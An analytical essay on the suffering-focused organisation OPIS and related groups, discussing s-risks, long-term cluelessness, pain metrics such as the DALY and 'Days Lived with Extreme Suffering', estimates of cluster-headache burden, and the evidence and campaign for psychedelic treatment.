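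OPIS's aim of promoting suffering prevention within AI safety has therefore produced mainly arguments, including an article for policymakers that Leighton wrote in the same month. Persuading an AI company or regulator to assess suffering routinely would be a bigger achievement. CRS has also moved towards this subject, and the two organisations are now close on AI policy. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, which is also on CRS's website, warns that AI could increase suffering by intensifying conflict, strengthening harmful institutions or concentrating power.

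### Distant numbers and present relief

The best reason to work on s-risks is the number of possible victims. Suppose a catastrophe would put 10¹⁸ beings in agony and a research project lowers its probability by one in a trillion. The project would spare an expected million beings, 800 times the 1,250 patients Leighton expected his hypothetical $50,000 morphine campaign to help. The figures for the catastrophe are invented, but the project would still help more beings in expectation if they were much lower.

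Leighton cannot reject this kind of sum on principle, because he thinks the number of instances of suffering matters, along with their intensity and duration. He objects to aggregation that weighs agony against happiness or milder pain, but this does not rule out counting people in equal agony.

Leighton complains that people too easily accept smaller risks once they think about astronomical ones. This is a weak reply to the argument from numbers, since choosing to work on the larger problem does not mean accepting the smaller one. It is a stronger objection to the definition of an s-risk. A future with a million torture victims in every generation would be horrible but might not qualify as an s-risk, so people who planned only to avoid s-risks could regard it as a success. He would rather aim to prevent all extreme suffering, as far as possible.

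A better reason for OPIS to work on present pain is that people can check the results. An hour after giving a patient morphine, a nurse can ask whether the pain has eased. Nobody can check whether a paper on AI bargaining has made a catastrophe less likely, and the paper could make one more likely by showing people how to make effective threats. Leighton also hopes that relieving suffering now will make compassion more normal and so influence later values, but this influence is as hard to check as the effects of CLR's work.

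Long-term cluelessness turns this difficulty into the general objection that we have no idea which actions make the long-term future better or worse. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has worked at CLR, argued in 2025 that cluelessness undermines our reasons to work on effective altruism's causes. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and an earlier companion essay, Vinding doubts that we are completely clueless but asks what would follow if we were.

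He imagines someone who is 95% confident that all consequences count and 5% confident that only reasonably predictable ones do. If this person is clueless about the total consequences, they can't use the first view to choose what to do, so they can follow the second, however little confidence they have in it, without going against the first. The million beings in the example above would drop out of the calculation unless researchers could realistically estimate the effects of their project, but the morphine patients would remain.

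Future suffering still counts on this view. In one of Vinding's toy models, the population grows steadily while the weight of future events shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, and 99% of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, with faster growth as people spread into space, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years. A discount rate of just under 1% a year gives roughly the 700-year result, and halving the rate would about double the period, so the cut-off depends heavily on the choice of rate. Vinding acknowledges that the parameters could vary widely and leaves open which version is best.

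The argument also works only if we are completely clueless. If there is even weak evidence that a project makes an s-risk less likely, then on the view that all consequences count, the huge numbers involved again count in favor of the project. This is why Vinding can take cluelessness seriously and still think that CRS should work on s-risks.

Vinding also suggests relying on virtue where calculation gives no answer. A general who can stop his soldiers from torturing people should do so, even if he cannot predict the consequences centuries from now. For the same reason, someone who can save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive should save the 1,000. On its website, OPIS tries to move ethics away from judging how virtuous people are. Even so, this appeal to virtue may be the best defence of OPIS's work for dying patients, because a compassionate person would give them morphine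 without first predicting the long-term consequences.

Cluelessness is a bigger problem for OPIS's newer work. We can see whether a government holds a citizens' assembly or changes a drug law, but not whether either will prevent agony in the distant future. OPIS has given up some of the certainty that distinguished it from CRS and CLR by moving its focus from morphine to governance.

### Relations with mainstream effective altruism

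Leighton openly argues with the movement. He told forum readers that his book grew partly out of ten years of conversations with effective altruists, during which he came to think that some of their mainstream ideas about value could be challenged. CRS also tries to build its own community. In its notice *Essay contest*, it invites writing on space expansion and future suffering, and one week of its online course on suffering-focused ethics covers whether such views are implausible or merely unfashionable.

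CLR has had to work more closely with people who are optimistic about the future because some of them fund it. In 2019 its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy produced two sets of guidelines for writing about the long-term future. In his, Beckstead encouraged writers to mention the concerns of people who prioritise s-risks. In its own, the foundation asked writers with pessimistic views to express them with more nuance and to stress cooperation between people with different values.

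OPIS did not write either set of guidelines. Simon Knutsson, Vinding's co-author on the introduction to suffering-focused ethics, criticised the guidelines in an online essay that year because he feared they would discourage people from stating pessimistic views openly. Careless writing about whether the future is worth having could alienate allies or even encourage violence, but guidelines backed by a major funder can also make people censor themselves.

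## OPIS and the Qualia Research Institute on measuring pain and treating cluster headaches

OPIS and the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) work together closely on cluster headache. Both think standard health statistics hide extreme pain, and both want patients to have legal access to psychedelics. But their estimates of how much agony the disorder causes differ by a factor of about a hundred.

### Why the DALY barely registers brief agony

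In the DALY, each year lived with a disease counts in proportion to a disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The Global Burden of Disease project, the main source of such figures, does not count headaches as a cause of death. For headaches the total is therefore

people affected × share of the year spent in attacks × disability weight.

About 1.16 billion people have migraine, and they spend roughly 8.5% of the year in attacks. At a disability weight of 0.44, that gives about 43 million DALYs a year. Cluster headache, which the project does not list separately, affects about 3 million adults, who spend around 2.4% of the year in attacks. Even at the maximum weight of 1, it would account for only about 74,000 DALYs a year, less than one five-hundredth of the migraine figure. Alfredo Parra, who studies cluster headache at QRI, calls this a "rounding error"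 in *How much should we value averting a Day Lived in Extreme Suffering* (2025).

A better weight would not change much. Parra's *Most painful condition known to mankind* describes a 2025 symposium in Stockholm where the president-elect of the International Headache Society proposed listing cluster headache separately with a weight of 0.70. Few conditions have weights that high, but the total would still be about 52,000 DALYs.

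A low total can be correct for rare and brief conditions, because they take up less of humanity's time. The problem is that the weight is capped, so an hour of agony can never count for more than the loss of an hour of life. Parra asks readers to imagine an hour of surgery without anaesthetic, with no risk of death and no pain afterwards. It would count for at most 1/8,760 of a DALY, yet most people would give up far more than an hour of life to avoid it.

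In *From Ethics to Action*, a chapter of *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton also objects that researchers set the weights by asking healthy people to compare conditions they have never had. He adds that if a patient's suicide counted towards the total, the years of life lost would matter more than the pain that drove the patient to it. The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) had noticed a similar problem in its 2020 review of pain. The weights for terminal cancer were 0.540 with pain relief and 0.569 without it, as if morphine made almost no difference. The WELLBY at least relies on people's judgments of their own lives, but it values a one-point change equally anywhere on the scale, so raising someone from 1 to 2 is worth no more than raising someone from 8 to 9.

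Leighton proposes two further measures. Years Lived with Severe Suffering (YLSS) counts time at about 7/10 or above, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (DLES) counts time at about 9/10 or above. Someone who spends an hour a day at 9/10 for 24 days accumulates one DLES. He chose days for the second measure so that short periods of agony would show up. He wants health economists to use both alongside the existing measures. He does not want to move large sums away from patients with moderate suffering.

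### How much worse the worst pain might be

QRI thinks ordinary pain scales cover too narrow a range of intensity. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. Taken literally, a 0 to 10 scale allows only a tenfold range.

In 2019 they surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents described their worst and second-worst pains and estimated how many times worse the first had been, then did the same for pleasures. Of 110 responses, 13 probably came from bots or people who weren't taking the survey seriously. Removing unclear or inconsistent answers left 77. The median estimate was that the worst pain had been twice as bad as the second-worst, and the median ratio for pleasures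 was also two.

The survey measured only the gap between each person's worst and second-worst pains, and the gaps between milder pains may be much smaller. Somebody whose worst pain was a kidney stone and whose second-worst was a broken arm gave no information about the gap between a headache and a stubbed toe. If every step down from the worst pain halved the intensity, seven steps would cover more than a hundredfold range, and seven seems a small number of steps for a lifetime of pains. But the survey can't confirm that the halving continues. People may also say "twice as bad" when they just mean "a lot worse". Twelve of the 77 gave their second-worst pain a higher score than their worst, so some of them clearly struggled with the numbers.

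Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations, which matched the answers better with a long-upper-tailed distribution than with a bell curve. They describe the support as tentative and want a larger survey.

They consider several objections to the theory itself. One is that intense feelings probably use energy, so evolution should have made them only as strong as they need to be. They reply that pain may have to combine many signals that rarely occur together, which would require a lot of spare capacity. Another is that our senses become less sensitive as a stimulus grows, as hearing does with loud sounds. They answer that pain might still get worse by amounts too small for the sufferer to detect.

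This answer fits awkwardly with their defence against a different worry, that the hundredfold range is just a choice of units. In that defence, they imagine slowly increasing someone's pain and counting each change the person notices, and they expect many more steps if the hypothesis is true. But if people notice a pain getting worse only when it rises by about 10%, a hundredfold range contains about 48 steps and a tenfold range about 24, so the count would not show how much wider the first range is.

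Their most plausible suggestion is that the scale has a "kink". People may use it roughly linearly up to about 8 and then squeeze everything worse into the last two points. This would fit HLI's early evidence that many people treat wellbeing scales as linear, since HLI asked about ordinary life rather than agony. It would also explain why cluster headache patients sometimes rate an attack at 11 or 12 out of 10.

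### Parra's estimate and the comparison with migraine

Parra (2024), in *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches*, multiplied prevalence, frequency, duration and intensity. He took prevalence from a review of 16 studies, which found that 53 in 100,000 adults have the disorder in a given year. He assumed that 80% of patients have the episodic form, with bouts that typically last 1 to 12 weeks, and 20% have the chronic form, with little or no respite. During a bout, patients have a little over three attacks a day on average. He based intensity on studies in which patients had rated their attacks in a diary.

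He then simulated 3,036 patients and scaled up the results to estimate that patients worldwide spend about 74,200 person-years in pain each year, including 46,200 at 7/10 or above and 13,600 at 9/10 or above. Multiplying the last figure by 365 gives almost 5 million DLES, or about 1.6 per patient. Parra's later journal article lowers the total to about 3.1 million, mainly because he reduced the share of attacks he treats as severe. The article gives a plausible range of 700,000 to 11 million.

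The intensity data are the weakest part of Parra's model. In one diary study, 69% of patients rated a typical untreated attack at 9 or above, but in another the median rating for untreated attacks was 7. The model's share of chronic patients may also be too high, since *Chronic Cluster Headache Is a Rare Disease* puts it at 3.5% to 13.7%. In the model, untreated chronic patients average 596 hours a year in pain, compared with 99 for treated episodic patients, so a lower chronic share would reduce the total. On the other hand, pain ratings in the model cannot exceed 10/10, even for worse pain.

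Parra also asked how heavily we would have to weight intense pain for cluster headache to cause a larger total burden than migraine. With his example figures for migraine, the weight has to rise about sixfold with each point on the pain scale. If an hour at 10/10 counts as 1, an hour at 9/10 counts as 0.18, an hour at 8/10 as 0.03 and an hour at 7/10 as 0.005. An hour at 10/10 is then as bad as 200 hours at 7/10, or about ten million hours at 1/10.

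The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis is not enough to put cluster headache ahead of migraine. It holds that valence spans at least a hundredfold range, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy told Parra privately that their central estimate was closer to ten-thousandfold. That is about as steep as another weighting Parra tried, which still ranked migraine first. The result could change if the weights rose abruptly near the top of the pain scale, or if all pain below 7/10 were ignored. In the second case, weights of 0.17, 0.32 and 0.58 for pain at 7, 8 and 9 are enough to put cluster headache first.

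Migraine is so common that Parra's numbers do not establish his view that anyone who cares only about pain at 9/10 or above should clearly give cluster headache priority. People spend roughly 98 million person-years in migraine attacks each year. If one hour in 7,000 of that time reached 9/10, migraine would cause as much extreme pain as cluster headache does in his model.

Parra's example assumes that migraines cause almost no pain at that level. He has some evidence from a survey of 1,604 cluster headache patients, in which the 663 who also had migraine rated it 5.4 on average, compared with about 9.7 for cluster headache. But an average doesn't show how painful the worst attacks are. His better argument is that extreme pain is concentrated in relatively few cluster headache patients, so an effective treatment could prevent a lot of it without reaching a billion people.

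### Five million days or five hundred million

*How to quantify global human suffering?* reports an online survey that OPIS conducted between September 2024 and March 2025. The 485 respondents chose up to three conditions that had caused some of their worst suffering and estimated how much of a year they had spent at different intensities. The 45 usable responses for cluster headache averaged 2,687 hours a year at 9/10 or above, or 112 DLES. If about one person in 2,000 has the disorder, that implies around 500 million DLES a year worldwide.

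The two estimates differ partly because Parra counted pain during attacks, while OPIS asked about suffering of every kind, including dread of the next attack. OPIS also recruited through patient groups and asked only about people's worst conditions, so it probably heard from people with unusually severe cases. Parra's model, by contrast, includes patients whose treatment makes attacks less frequent.

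Recall errors probably account for much of the rest. Adding up a year of attacks is hard, and OPIS suspects that people labelled long stretches as extreme when only the peaks were. As a rough check, Leighton calculated that an untreated episodic patient with three hours of severe attacks a day for three months would have about 11 DLES a year, and a chronic patient with the same attacks all year would have 45. Averaging across the two groups gives about 17.

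| Estimate | DLES per patient per year | DLES worldwide per year |
|---|---|---|
| Parra, 2024 model | 1.6 | 5 million |
| Parra's later article | 1 | 3.1 million |
| Leighton's rough check | 17 | 50–70 million, if it held for all patients |
| OPIS pilot survey | 112 | 500 million |

Leighton's figure is still at least ten times Parra's, largely because he assumes that patients have no effective treatment and spend three hours in pain of 9/10 or above on every day of a bout. It is best read as an estimate for badly affected patients.

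OPIS also asked people to rate their suffering as they filled in the form. Of 42 respondents who currently had cluster headache and had listed it first, four gave a rating of 9 or 10. If that proportion held all year, the 42 would average about 35 DLES each. But four people are too few for a reliable estimate, and hardly anyone completes a survey during a severe attack.

Thirteen people with tinnitus averaged 119 DLES, slightly more than the cluster headache patients, and nine people who chose loneliness averaged 90. Severe tinnitus and loneliness may well be that bad for a few people. Respondents may also have meant different things by 9/10, in which case adding their answers together is misleading. OPIS suggests defining 10/10 only as "literally unbearable" in the next survey, without also asking people to imagine the worst suffering possible.

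### One total or several

Parra's model can combine all pain into a single weighted total, although he also reports DLES for readers who reject such totals. Leighton rejects them, in line with his view that lesser pains never add up to agony. He wants separate categories so that large amounts of milder discomfort cannot hide the worst suffering.

DLES uses a crude cut-off, treating an hour at 9/10 as equal to an hour at 10/10 while ignoring an hour at 8.9. If the scale has a kink, the biggest differences in intensity lie within the band that DLES lumps together. Leighton replies that we don't need to rank degrees of unbearable suffering, since all of it deserves very high priority. This is reasonable when the choice is between agony and mild discomfort, but less helpful to a health ministry that can fund only one of two pain clinics.

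Separate measures also leave governments to decide how to weigh agony against other things. Parra addresses this question more directly and discusses ways to put a price on preventing a DLES, such as looking at what countries already spend on anaesthesia. He cites a study by Ubel and colleagues in which people's ratings of each condition implied that curing one person with appendicitis was worth as much as curing 10 people with constant, often severe headaches. When the researchers asked them to make the trade directly, the number was 800. The appendicitis patients would have died without treatment, so the study is mainly about death rather than pain, but it suggests that scores on a single scale can badly understate how much priority people give to the worst off.

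The sharpest exchange about OPIS's survey concerned life satisfaction. Respondents who currently had cluster headache rated their lives at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.8 for the survey overall and 6.7 in OECD countries. A cure that raised these patients to the OECD average would be worth only 1.2 WELLBYs per patient per year, a small benefit for ending what they describe as torture.

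A reader asked whether a patient who rates their life satisfaction at 5 out of 10 would change places with a healthy person in a poor country who rates theirs at 2. If so, the score is missing something, and if not, perhaps the money should go to the poorer person. The reader suspected the score was missing something, but was uneasy about overruling what people say about their own lives.

Leighton reversed the question, asking whether the person at 2 out of 10 would accept several hours of excruciating attacks a day, for two or three months a year, in exchange for moving to a rich country. Only someone who had experienced both lives could answer, and he doubts that many would choose the headaches. He thinks patients rate their lives fairly well because staying positive helps them cope and many get strong support from one another.

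He is right that life satisfaction does not capture this suffering. In the survey, the two had a correlation of −0.52, so differences in current suffering accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in life satisfaction. But he trusts people's ratings of their suffering while stressing the biases in how they rate their lives. A patient who calls an attack unbearable and her life good may be right about both, and people who set budgets using only one of those answers ignore something she cares about.

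### The campaign for treatment

Patients are badly served, however these disputes are settled. *Current treatment options for cluster headache*, a 2023 consensus article, reports an average delay of six years before diagnosis. According to the clinical guideline *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, the disorder leads 55% of patients to consider suicide. The usual treatments for an attack are oxygen and drugs called triptans, and only a little over half of the patients who use either find it very or completely effective. In 2019, fewer than half of patients in the European Union had unrestricted access to standard treatments.

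OPIS published a policy paper on psilocybin in 2020, several years before QRI began organised campaigning. The Canadian permission followed in June 2024, but it was not a general approval of a medicine. OPIS has also been preparing a case series with a neurologist in Zurich who can legally prescribe psychedelics. A case series describes how a doctor's patients fared and has no comparison group.

In November 2025 QRI launched ClusterFree, which campaigns for access to treatment and supports research. Parra leads it, Gómez-Emilsson is a co-founder, and Leighton sits on its advisory board with Bob Wold of the patient group Clusterbusters. This is the clearest organisational tie between OPIS and any of its three neighbours. There is also a funding link, since Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic Ventures, paid for Parra's 2024 study. ClusterFree began with one global open letter and 11 national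 ones urging governments and medical bodies to act, particularly by easing restrictions on psychedelics. It also suggests donating to OPIS.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, signed a letter and wrote a newspaper column on the subject in December 2025. He asked why doctors are not allowed to prescribe psychedelics when the evidence for them is strong. Some effective altruists thought he had overstated that evidence.

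Most of the evidence comes from patients' own reports. In a 2006 study of 53 people who had used psilocybin or LSD, 22 of the 26 who had tried psilocybin during an attack said it stopped the attack, and 25 of 48 psilocybin users said it ended a bout. Bouts end by themselves within weeks or months, so the second figure is weak evidence that psilocybin ended them. The people who volunteer for such studies may also be those the drugs helped most.

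Controlled trials are few and small. The review that Singer relied on found four clinical trials and described their results as less reliable because they had few participants. These trials mostly tested whether a psychedelic makes attacks less frequent, and the benefits looked more modest than patients' accounts suggest. They did not test the most dramatic claim, that another psychedelic, DMT, can end an attack within seconds, and Singer noted that no published study had done so.

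A doctor who works in Uganda objected that even extraordinary recoveries can be psychological, and said he had seen patients who didn't react to a needle because of a psychological disorder. Supporters of DMT replied that in a trial of sumatriptan, a standard triptan, only 3% of patients on placebo were free of pain after ten minutes. The speed of the reported relief makes a placebo effect less likely. But it is unfair to compare the most striking stories with the average result of a trial, since the few placebo patients who were free of pain after ten minutes would also have had striking stories.

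Leighton believes the combined evidence is overwhelming, and that patients in such pain would have a right to try these drugs even if there were doubts. The doctor wanted larger trials before regulators approve anything for sale, though he admitted he would probably obtain the drug illegally for a relative who was convinced it worked. A government could accommodate both positions by not prosecuting patients, or by allowing supervised use in severe cases, while still requiring trials before a company may market a drug.

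Better evidence may be coming. In 2026, ClusterFree's *The most painful condition known to medicine demands urgent action* announced that a placebo-controlled trial of LSD was recruiting chronic patients at two Dutch hospitals. Chronic patients get little natural respite, so researchers are less likely to mistake the end of a bout for an effect of the drug. A company has also raised money to test a compound related to psilocybin as a preventive treatment. Researchers at Yale have been planning or running a survey of DMT users, but a survey cannot replace a trial. If DMT works as well as patients report, a trial comparing it with placebo would need very few participants. Comparing it with sumatriptan would take longer, because many patients believe sumatriptan causes further attacks, and researchers would have to follow participants for months to test this.
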